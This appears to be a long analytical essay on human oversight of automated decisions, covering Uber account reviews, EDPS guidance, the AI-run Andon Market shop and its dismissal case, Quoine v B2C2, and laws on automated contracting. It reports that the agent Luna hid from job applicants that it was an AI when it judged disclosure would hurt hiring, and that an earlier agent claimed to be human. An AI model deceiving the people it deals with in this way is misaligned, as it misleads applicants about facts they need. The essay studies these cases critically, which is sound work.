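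Htin's main example also involves Uber. In 2018 one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver's lapse was serious, but American accident investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to ensure the driver was paying attention. People monitor machines badly when they rarely have to intervene.

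The Amsterdam ruling was an exception to this pattern because the court held Uber responsible, not the two reviewers. Article 14 likewise places its duties on companies. The criticism therefore applies less to the text of these laws than to what might happen later. An employer might discipline the reviewer, or a court in a negligence case might ask why the person in charge did not intervene.

Htin would make the deployer liable for negligence if it appoints an overseer without designing the work around what people can do. One suggestion is to add deliberate friction, such as having a judge record their reasoning before seeing a risk score. Similarly, an Uber reviewer could read the trip records and write down a view before seeing the fraud signal.

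Htin uses an American formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, to decide when a company should have taken a precaution. A company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose recording a view takes each of two reviewers five extra minutes, at €30 an hour, so the precaution costs €5 a case. If it saves one driver in every hundred cases from a wrongful closure that would cost them €5,000, it prevents an average loss of €50 a case, so the company should adopt it. In practice, the hard part is estimating the one-in-a-hundred rate, which requires the company to track its mistakes.

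### Review before the harm

A right to human review after a decision works when the decision can be fully reversed. *The European Union general data protection regulation* gives the example of an insurer that sets a customer's terms automatically but lets her phone and ask a person to reconsider. The insurer can change the contract and refund the difference. A driver who gets an account back after ten days has still lost ten days' earnings, unless Uber pays compensation. When an AI agent sends cryptocurrency to a stranger, as Lobstar Wilde did, a reviewer may only be able to confirm the mistake.

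*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, therefore focuses on oversight while a system is running. The EDPS considers this stage potentially the most consequential because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

Uber could object that waiting for a review lets fraud continue. Suppose its software flags 1,000 drivers, 950 of them correctly, and a review takes ten days. If each dishonest driver overcharges passengers by €20 a day, letting everyone work until the review costs passengers €190,000. If each driver would earn €120 a day, suspending everyone costs the 50 innocent drivers €60,000. With these figures, suspension costs less overall unless more than about one flag in seven is wrong.

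That comparison leaves out who pays. Uber could refund each passenger a few euros, while each innocent driver loses €1,200 and may miss the rent. A one-day review would help both groups by cutting the costs to €19,000 and €6,000. Uber could also let drivers suspected of taking detours keep working while it withholds the disputed part of the fare, and reserve immediate suspension for threats to passengers' safety.

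If nobody can reverse an action, the company needs a safeguard that works beforehand, such as the clearance periods and spending caps proposed for AI agents that make payments.

### What the supervisor's guidance adds

The EDPS guidance does not interpret the law, so a company can't rely on it as a legal test. But it is more specific than the British statute about what makes oversight work. It draws on research by Sterz and colleagues and requires that overseers have a means of intervening, the relevant information, the authority to override and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to protecting the people affected. It makes the organisation responsible for giving overseers time to review.

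The requirement about intentions covers a problem that the four conditions used so far leave out. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated demands for welfare repayments from 2016 to 2019, staff could in theory override the system. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without checking them properly. The guidance also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who showed no preference for fair recommendations over unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. A fraud team praised for closing accounts could behave the same way.

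Authority can also be purely formal. Poland's job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

The EDPS says that an organisation whose reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is operating autonomously and supervise it accordingly. This would make it harder for a company to treat having a reviewer as a safeguard in itself.

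### Evidence that review is real

Uber lost partly because it had no figures to offer. The table lists records that a court or regulator could request from any company that says people review its software's decisions.

| Evidence | What to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | When each reviewer opened and closed the file | A few seconds, even for complicated cases |
| Rate of overrides | How often each reviewer rejected the software's finding, and how often appeals succeeded | Almost no overrides, but many successful appeals |
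| Authority | Who can reverse a finding, and any targets or disciplinary rules | A reviewer needs a manager's permission to disagree but not to agree |
| Information seen | The reviewer's screen and a log of the files opened | A score and a summary, with no trip records or reply from the driver |

A company that kept no time logs can still supply staffing figures. For example, ten reviewers who each spend 35 hours a week on cases have a total of 21,000 minutes. If the software flags 3,000 drivers that week and two people must review each one, they have an average of three and a half minutes per review. That might be enough time to confirm that someone used a stolen identity, but probably not to interview a driver about a detour.

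Override rates are informative only when the sample is large enough. If 5% of flags are wrong, a perfect reviewer would still find nothing to overturn in 20 cases more than a third of the time. In 300 cases, the chance is about one in five million. A reviewer who has overturned nothing after 300 cases is therefore either missing errors or checking flags that are wrong far less than 5% of the time.

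The company could test whether its reviewers provide a safeguard by mixing in cases whose answer it already knows. For example, it could take the records of drivers it has cleared and alter them so that the software flags them. A reviewer who confirms fraud in most of these cases is not providing a safeguard. The company should run this test before it starts closing accounts, and use copies of the records so that nobody loses work because of it.

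## Andon Market: an AI manager that hires and dismisses staff

In August 2026 an AI agent called Luna recommended that Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, dismiss an employee who was usually late, and the shop's owner, Andon Labs, did so. News reports attributed the dismissal to AI, although Andon Labs staff had started the process and steered it towards that result. The reports understated the human role, whereas Uber had claimed human review of decisions without being able to show that people had influenced them.

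Andon Labs is a research startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. It had worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that this agent lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A second phase with a better model and tools largely ended the losses, but Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors.

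### What Luna ran and what people kept

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop opened on 1 April 2026. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line and images from a security camera. Customers pick up an old-fashioned telephone and tell Luna what they are buying, and it adds up the bill on a nearby iPad, according to Moneywise. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, though reports differ on which one.

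People kept the following:

- Legal employment. Andon Labs employs the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- Signatures and formalities. The company signed the lease and helped with difficult tasks such as permits.
- The final decision on dismissal. Andon Labs' staff reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out.
- A veto. The company says it steps in if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision.

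In its launch post, Andon Labs wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now."

The budget limits Luna's spending but not the shop's total cost, because Andon Labs is the tenant and owes the rent. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, which comes to $270,000 over the lease. After five months the shop's balance had fallen to $61,186, according to LobsterBlog. That is an average drop of about $7,800 a month, and at that rate the remaining money would last about eight months. In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely.

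Andon Labs tried to stay out of the shop's daily work but could not do so completely. When NBC News (2026) visited in the shop's second week, an Andon Labs employee was helping customers check out.

### Hiring by phone

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. That is a sensible reason for a shop to give. Andon Labs had only one small shop to staff, so it could probably have read every rejection, unlike an employer that uses software to screen thousands of applicants.

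On the calls, Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When asked about this, Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", and that the information would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna withheld the fact when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring.

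The reason Luna gave is the best argument for disclosure, because if the information would put some applicants off, they should have it before they accept. Luna's staff have had very different reactions to working for it. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called the manager "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others called the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

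Andon Labs could have told every applicant that the interviewer was an AI by starting each call with a recorded message that Luna could not switch off. An instruction to be honest would still rely on Luna's judgement when honesty conflicted with filling the job, and its earlier behaviour suggested that it might put filling the job first.

### Mistakes and how they came to light

Luna left the shop without staff on the shop's second day. It noticed that day and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Another time, it booked a technician and an Andon Labs employee for early on a Sunday, when the employee was not due to work.

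Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it did not need on the shop floor, where visitors could see them. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports another excessive order in its title. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it made a mistake in an alphabetical menu of locations. The menu was on Yelp according to The Next Web, but on Taskrabbit according to Blockchain News (2026). A mistake like this can't go unnoticed for long because the painter has to come to the shop.

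Customers found some of the faults. Two staff members of a psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, visited in June and tried to buy two mugs. Nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take cash or a card, and Luna, which could have solved the problem, was offline. The customers then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which it sent failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

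Luna approved shifts for an employee on seven consecutive days, which may have breached California's labour rules. Andon Labs, as the employer, would bear any liability. A company that intervenes only in illegal decisions still has to check routine ones, such as shift approvals, to find those that break the law.

Luna could also be strict. After seeing an employee using a phone during a quiet hour in a security camera still, it tightened the handbook's rules on phones. Claw Times, citing NBC News, quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying "it feels dystopian". Luna made the new rule soon after seeing the image, but it left an existing rule on lateness unused for months. Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at keeping track of information over long periods and acting on it unprompted.

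### The dismissal, step by step

The Japanese site TechFeed gives the most detailed sequence of events, in a summary of a report on Andon Labs' findings. Other accounts add the wording of the prompts.

1. Six days before the hiring, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna logged six of the 17 and let the other 11 pass. The employee also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.
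3. A member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the phrase "a deep memory search". In TechFeed's version, the request also mentioned grounds for dismissal.
4. Luna found the rules and proposed a warning.
5. The staff member replied that several formal conversations had already taken place, including a written warning, and asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
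6. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal. It listed lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
7. Luna advised that the news should come in a conversation, which meant that a person had to deliver it. Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

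Petersson admitted that the question was leading and made clear which decision the company expected, according to Nasha Niva, a Belarusian outlet retelling a report in *Time*.

Under Luna's rule, the employee should have received a warning much earlier. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. Even without the 11 missing entries, Luna's log contained six late arrivals, enough for a written warning under the handbook if three of them fell within 30 days. Nothing prompted Luna to compare the log with the rule.

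### Who had warned the employee?

Sources disagree on whether Luna gave earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had spent months issuing increasingly strong warnings and arranging extra training. *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (Goryachev, 2026), an adviser's commentary on the case, concludes that Luna let every late shift pass without a warning.

Andon Labs' own findings, as TechFeed reports them, support Goryachev's account of what Luna did unprompted. The company counted 27 unexcused late arrivals under Luna and Mona, the agent that runs its Stockholm café, and neither agent issued a warning. The agents also approved all 26 requests for time off. LobsterBlog adds that the reply to late staff was "no worries".

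Yet the staff member told Luna that a written warning already existed. Most likely, people at Andon Labs gave that warning, or had Luna give it, after the company made its count. If Luna had been escalating warnings by itself for months, it probably would not have proposed another warning first, unless it had lost track of those as well. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also says a person had to tell Luna about the earlier warnings.

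The handbook calls for a warning if an employee has never had one and allows dismissal if they have. The second prompt gave Luna both a relevant fact and a strong hint. Luna might have recommended dismissal on the fact alone, so its change from a warning to dismissal does not prove that it gave way to pressure.

### Seven models on the same case

Andon Labs then replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time. More capable models tended to recommend it more consistently, but GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs had no explanation. After a user of the social network X predicted that an older model, GPT-4o, would not dismiss anyone, the company tested it and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of its runs.

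Three runs are too few to tell similar models apart. A model that recommends dismissal in 80% of runs has about a 50% chance of recommending it in all three. Likewise, a model with GPT-4o's 20% rate has about a 50% chance of never recommending it in three runs, so GPT-5.6 Terra may be no more lenient than GPT-4o. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the four models that always recommended dismissal and the one that never did.

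The same conduct could get an employee dismissed or given a second chance, depending on which model the employer uses. In Project Deal, people could not tell which model was bargaining for them. Staff at a shop like this one would be even less able to tell whether an update had made their manager stricter.

The replays also leave out the most important failure, which was that Luna didn't look into the problem without being asked. They presumably included the company's prompts, and if so, they measured what each model recommends once somebody has asked it to look. Testing whether a model would act on its own would mean running each one for weeks with a full set of shift records and no reminder, then counting how many shifts pass before it acts.

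Petersson told reporters that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner, so the case is no evidence that AI managers are harsher than people. But he warned that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", which could make future AI managers worse to work for.

### Choosing a replacement

Luna's search for a replacement shows the effect of prompting more clearly, because Andon Labs reported answers from before and after it added information. One applicant's record contained several warning signs, including frequent job changes. The seven models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays and treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience.

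Andon Labs then reminded the models of the trouble with the dismissed employee. In 18 of the 21 replays, the models changed their recommendation to checking references before hiring, even though the applicant and application were the same.

In the shop itself, Luna could not reach any of the referees. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as happened in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one referee to respond before Luna could hire anyone. None did, and the applicant did not get the job.

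That condition was a much better control than the question about the "right fit". It blocked the hire whatever Luna recommended, and anyone who reads the file can see that Andon Labs imposed it. It may have been unfair, since referees can fail to reply for reasons unrelated to the applicant. But the applicant could at least challenge a stated rule and ask for time to find another referee.

### When a question works as an instruction

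Andon Labs met all four conditions for effective oversight. It knew how such agents fail, could read Luna's messages, had power over every employment decision as the legal employer, and had months to act. It still acted late, largely because it wanted to see what Luna would do. This delay bears on the European Data Protection Supervisor's requirement that overseers have "fitting intentions". A supervisor running an experiment may let a problem continue because the outcome is interesting, even while the employee's colleagues are waiting for someone to open the shop.

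Once it did act, a few sentences were enough. That makes prompting a powerful way to control an agent, but it can be hard to tell afterwards how much of the answer came from the person who asked. If the wholesaler's manager asks the purchasing agent, "Is this supplier really right for us?", the agent may well recommend a change. The manager might sincerely believe they had consulted it, although their wording hinted at the answer they wanted.

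One way to check whether the wording of a question affected Luna's answer is to give the model the same records several times with different questions. Andon Labs could have asked neutrally what should happen next, and then asked whether the employee deserved another chance. If Luna recommended dismissal both times, the records would explain the answer. If the answer changed with the wording, whoever worded the question made much of the decision. Each version should include the written warning, so that only the question changes.

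Htin's suggestion that reviewers record their own view first would also help here. If someone at Andon Labs had noted beforehand that the employee should probably go, the later agreement between the company and Luna would provide little independent confirmation.

### How the decision entered the record

*Time* broke the news under the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The summary of *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the dismissal to the AI. The entry's full title links the dismissal to financial losses, although the shop's balance had been falling since March. Anyone using such entries to count autonomous decisions by AI would include this one.

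Andon Labs disclosed in its post that it had prompted Luna, describing the case as one "where we had to remind her to act" and saying she had needed "a nudge". These admissions are fairly credible because they weaken the company's claim to a historic first.

An ordinary employer would have less reason to be so open. If a manager wanted to dismiss someone and kept questioning an AI agent until it agreed, the personnel file might contain only the final recommendation and its four grounds. The employee would not know that the agent had first proposed a warning, or that it had offered a two-week improvement plan as an alternative, and both facts would be useful in an appeal.

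The law should not let an employer avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. Goryachev points out that an American employer remains legally responsible for a dismissal, whatever produced the recommendation. But responsibility is easier to establish if, for each decision about a member of staff, the employer has kept every prompt and answer, the records the agent used, and the name of the person who prompted it.

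Elish's moral crumple zone can also work in reverse, when people blame software, which has no reputation or job to lose, for what a person did.

### Why ordinary firms may pay less attention

Andon Labs can watch its agents unusually closely. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on its AI-run vending machines, the company wrote that its network was small enough to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. Luna had hired only three people by the time of the dismissal. The company also has a professional interest in finding failures, and some interest in publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. Even if that is right, the publicity gave Andon Labs a reason most employers would not have to examine the dismissal in detail.

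A company with 4,000 employees who each work five shifts a week has 20,000 shifts a week to supervise. Reviewing only the dismissals that an agent recommends is more manageable. If it recommends 200 a year and each takes three hours to investigate, one person needs 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. But that person would have missed the case at Andon Market, because Luna recommended nothing for months.

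Goryachev suggests a report that lists every policy that went unenforced over a given period. Ordinary code could produce it by comparing clock-in times with the warnings on file, without relying on the agent's memory. At Andon Market, the report would have flagged the employee after the third late arrival. It should go to a person instead of triggering a warning automatically, because the handbook's rule covers only unexcused lateness and someone has to decide whether a sick child or a cancelled train is an excuse.

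Many executives expect to have fewer people available for such work. Goryachev cites a Gartner survey of 469 chief executives and other senior executives, in which 27% expected their organisations to operate mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028. These were expectations rather than plans, and respondents were not asked specifically about dismissals. But a company that removes its middle managers loses the people most likely to notice that one employee is always late.

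Human managers can also ask an AI leading questions about dismissing staff. Gilman (2025) wrote in Fortune about managers who ask AI whether to dismiss someone, and quoted a warning that companies without proper training and clear guidelines risk unfair decisions. These managers can describe the employee however they like, and the AI may have no shift records to check the description against, whereas Luna had six late arrivals in its own log.

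## Quoine v B2C2: contracts made between programs

Andon Labs could review Luna's recommendation before anyone lost a job, but a contract made between two programs may bind their owners before anyone knows it exists. Around midnight on 19 April 2017, trading programs on Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, swapped one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from them, sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding. None of the programs was an AI agent, but the judges had to decide whose knowledge counts when no human knows about a deal.

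### How a password change produced the price

Quoine ran the exchange and was its main market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can find someone to trade with. It made about 98% of the market-making trades. Its software, the Quoter Program, placed orders based on prices from other exchanges.

On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but overlooked some changes that the Quoter Program needed as a result. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no error message, because that notification was switched off. Over the next six days, traders used up the existing orders and hardly any remained. Three automatic steps followed:

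1. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange valued their positions using the offers still on its list, and with so few left, it concluded that they might be unable to repay.
2. To repay the loans, the exchange placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available, whatever that was.
3. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the 20 best offers on the list. With too few to go on, it used a fallback price that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written into the code. This was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the going rate was about 0.04.

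The exchange matched these orders in 13 trades. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. The software did not check whether customers could afford such purchases, so the exchange committed Pulsar to paying about 3,000 bitcoin when it had only around 13.5.

Quoine had six days to find the fault, compared with Knight's 45 minutes, but no alert gave anyone a reason to look. If the exchange had automatically refused any trade at more than ten times the previous day's average price, it would have stopped all 13 trades without an alert. A limit based on the most recent trade would have been less reliable, because Pulsar bought at higher and higher prices as it worked through the remaining offers, and the limit could have risen with them.

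### Who claimed what

Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6:15 with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine's chief technical officer, strongly encouraged by Pulsar, cancelled the trades and returned each side's currency. B2C2 argued that this broke the exchange's terms, which described a filled order as "irreversible". It also claimed that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

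Quoine pointed to a risk statement it had posted on its website in March 2017, which said it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of this clause for it to become part of their contracts. Quoine could therefore technically undo the trades but had no contractual right to. Stock exchanges avoid this problem with their rules on clearly erroneous trades.

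Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. The trial judge rejected it in 2019, and the appeal judges agreed by four to one. They unanimously rejected B2C2's claim about the trust, which made little difference to the result because B2C2 was still entitled to the proceeds under the contract. The trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship, and had left the amount of compensation for later.

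### What the programmer knew

A party cannot escape a contract just by showing that it made a mistake. Under Singapore law, the contract is void if the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. These rules assume that somebody on the other side was paying attention when the parties agreed, but at midnight on 19 April nobody at B2C2 knew that its program was selling anything.

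The majority held that there was still a contract, citing a 2007 English case in which software issued insurance policies that bound insurers who did not yet know about them. Quoine's customers and B2C2 had likewise chosen to trade through programs, and so had accepted whatever trades the programs made within their settings.

The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Such a program does only what its programmer wrote, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

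The majority extended the inquiry into knowledge of the mistake up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a programmer, or whoever was running the program, could discover the other side's mistake, leave the program on to profit from it, and argue that they hadn't known about it when the code was written.

The trial judge found that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the program running when the list was empty and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. Boonen had already lowered it from 50 bitcoin to 10, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that level. The judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority accepted this. To foresee the trades, Boonen would have had to predict a chain of events that began with Quoine's oversight. The majority gave his email little weight because he sent it after the trades, and someone who had planned to exploit such a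 mistake would not have reacted that way.

The majority also thought this was the wrong kind of mistake. Pulsar had assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was not a term of its contract with B2C2. As an English case of 1871 illustrates, a buyer who wrongly assumes that oats are old must still take them if the seller never promised old oats.

### What a reasonable trader would have thought

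Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this approach ignored the state of the market at the time of the trades. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the price resulted from a fundamental error. Boonen's email strongly suggested that the answer was yes. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them should not commit people to the results of an obvious breakdown.

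Mance would have let the court set the contracts aside without treating them as void from the start, so that it could protect innocent third parties. This protection mattered because B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because the same failure could have happened without fault, for instance if a mouse had chewed through a cable.

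The majority answered that the parties had not reserved a right to review trades, and a court should not give them a "last look" afterwards. This gives certainty to a trader who buys at a good price, resells within seconds and needs the first deal to stand. The dissent's test is easy to apply when the price is 250 times the market rate but much harder when it is one and a half times. The test would not undo a sale like that of Celine's bicycle for $38 in Project Deal, because the price looked plausible.

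The dissent reaches the fairer result on these facts, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But the majority's rule gives exchanges a strong reason to write a proper cancellation clause in advance.

### When nobody wrote the offer

The majority's reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop as computers replaced human actions, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, because the agent produces offers that no programmer wrote and may respond differently to the same facts.

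Suppose a supplier's AI agent misreads its price list and offers 100,000 cartons at 4 cents each instead of $1. The wholesaler's agent accepts a second later, committing the supplier to sell $100,000 of cartons for $4,000. The engineers who trained the wholesaler's model knew nothing about cartons. The purchasing manager wrote the agent's instructions and so comes closest to being its programmer, but told it only to get the lowest price, not whether to exploit mistakes. The manager also runs the system, but did not see the offer.

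The wholesaler would therefore probably keep the cartons under the majority's test. This result is awkward because an operator that can foresee less of its agent's behaviour supervises it less well, yet has an advantage in court, since the other side will find it harder to prove that the operator knew anything.

The majority left some room to avoid this. It asked whether the programmer knew of a type of mistake rather than the exact mistake, and it treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. Suppose the wholesaler tests its agent with 100 plainly mispriced offers, and the agent accepts 30 and queries the rest. The wholesaler now knows that the agent will accept some obviously mispriced offers. If it deploys the agent unchanged, a court might infer that the wholesaler was content to profit from them. A wholesaler that never ran the test might be better off, unless the court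 decided that a reasonable operator would have run it.

A court can learn less about intention from such tests than it could from B2C2's code. It could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to a choice Boonen had made and ask him why he made it. If the wholesaler's agent accepts the same offer in three replays out of ten, no line of code explains why the results differ.

The agent's log might provide other evidence, because an AI agent, unlike B2C2's program, can generate a sentence such as "this price is probably a mistake" just before it accepts an offer. If an employee had written that sentence, the supplier would have a strong case that the wholesaler knew about the mistake. It is an open question whether a court should treat text from a language model the same way.

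The wholesaler could also argue that the supplier was mistaken only about how well its own agent worked, which was an assumption like Pulsar's and not a mistake about a term. The supplier could reply that B2C2's program had quoted the price it was designed to quote, while its own agent had got the price wrong. The table assumes that the supplier wins that argument.

| What happened at the wholesaler | Majority's test | Dissent's test |
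|---|---|---|
| The instructions said to accept obvious pricing errors at once | Supplier can probably escape | Supplier can probably escape |
| The manager saw the 4-cent offer and let the agent accept it | Supplier can probably escape | Supplier can probably escape |
| Nobody foresaw or saw the 4-cent offer | Contract probably stands | Supplier can probably escape |
| The mistaken offer was 95 cents, and nobody noticed | Contract stands | Contract stands |

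The two tests differ only in the third row, but that row is likely to be the usual case for an agent that sends 600 offers an hour. The dissent's test is easier to apply there because it depends on the market price and does not require finding a programmer.

### The US act

American law allows programs to make contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Under Section 14 of the act, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the text enacted in that state. The section also covers a contract between a program and a person, such as someone who clicks "I agree" on a website.

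The act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but treats it as a tool, not a legal agent. The drafters answered the objection that no human intended the contract by saying that the intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. They had in mind systems such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within set limits and a supplier's computer that confirms the order. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt.

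Section 14 would not have decided Quoine's case, because it does not change the ordinary law of mistake. The wholesaler could use the section to show that the carton deal was a contract, but the supplier could still ask a court to undo the deal.

### The UN model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts laws that countries can adopt, goes further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The UN General Assembly resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which passed without a vote, recommends that all countries consider the model law. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

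UNCITRAL (2025) published the model law with a guide to each article. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 covers attribution, which means treating a machine's act as the act of a person or firm. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the act is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The law expressly covers non-deterministic systems.

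The user does not have to own or operate the system. If the wholesaler buys cartons through an AI agent that runs on another company's servers, the purchases are normally still the wholesaler's. The guide lists factors that may matter in unclear cases, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The wholesaler may have a claim against the software company, but the model law leaves that to other rules.

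UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, much as the majority did in Singapore. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much.

#### Unexpected outputs

Countries can choose whether to include Article 8, which deals with unexpected actions. It would stop the wholesaler from relying on the 4-cent offer if two things were true:

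- the supplier could not reasonably have expected its agent to make the offer
- the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the supplier did not expect it.

This seems to favour the supplier, since any carton buyer would recognise 4 cents as an error. But the supplier might fail the first condition if it already knew that its agent sometimes misread price lists. The better an operator understands its agent's faults, the harder it may be to call them unexpected. That seems right if the supplier did nothing about the fault, but less so if it had tried to fix it and reasonably believed it had succeeded.

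The second condition does not clearly resolve the disagreement in *Quoine*. A court that asks what B2C2 should have known while its staff were asleep may conclude that it should have known nothing, while a court that asks what a reasonable person would have understood on seeing the price reaches the dissent's result. The guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation", which could support either reading when nobody is watching.

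Parties can also override Article 8 by agreement, and the guide encourages them to make their own arrangements for unexpected results. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms that companies could use. The European Law Institute has not adopted it.

The wholesaler and its regular suppliers could agree that either side may cancel an order within 24 hours if the price is less than half or more than twice the average of the last 20 orders. If the average were $1, the clause would cover the 4-cent offer but not one at 95 cents. Software could flag the affected orders, so the manager would have only a handful to review. Nobody would have to prove what anyone knew. The clause would not help with a new supplier because there would be no earlier orders to average.

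### A logo contract signed by two AI agents

On 18 June 2026 the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that two AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian* describes it as a Ricardian contract, a form Ian Grigg introduced in 1996 to link a legal text to computer-readable data. According to *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, the contract was for a logo and had a single milestone. The agents agreed on the terms in plain language and signed through a standard e-signature service. A Shodai smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically, was to act once the milestone was met.

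This is the companies' own account of a product they were promoting. One small job is also little evidence of how such agents would handle a disputed contract. The claim to be first applies only to a Ricardian contract between AI agents. Programs had been making binding contracts for years, as the trades on Quoine's exchange show.

Each agent had a registered company through which it could sign. Before they could negotiate, the agents also needed the e-signature service, Shodai's software and a server, which was in Kent, Ohio. People had designed these systems and the legal forms, even if software completed some of the paperwork. Judging how much control people kept also requires knowing who chose the job, who set the budget and who could have refused the deal.

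If an American state's law applies, the contract is unlikely to be invalid just because no human reviewed it. Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces Ohio's version of section 14. A server's location does not by itself determine which state's law applies. The two companies would be the parties to the contract. Whether an AI agent should be able to hold its own rights and duties is a separate question.

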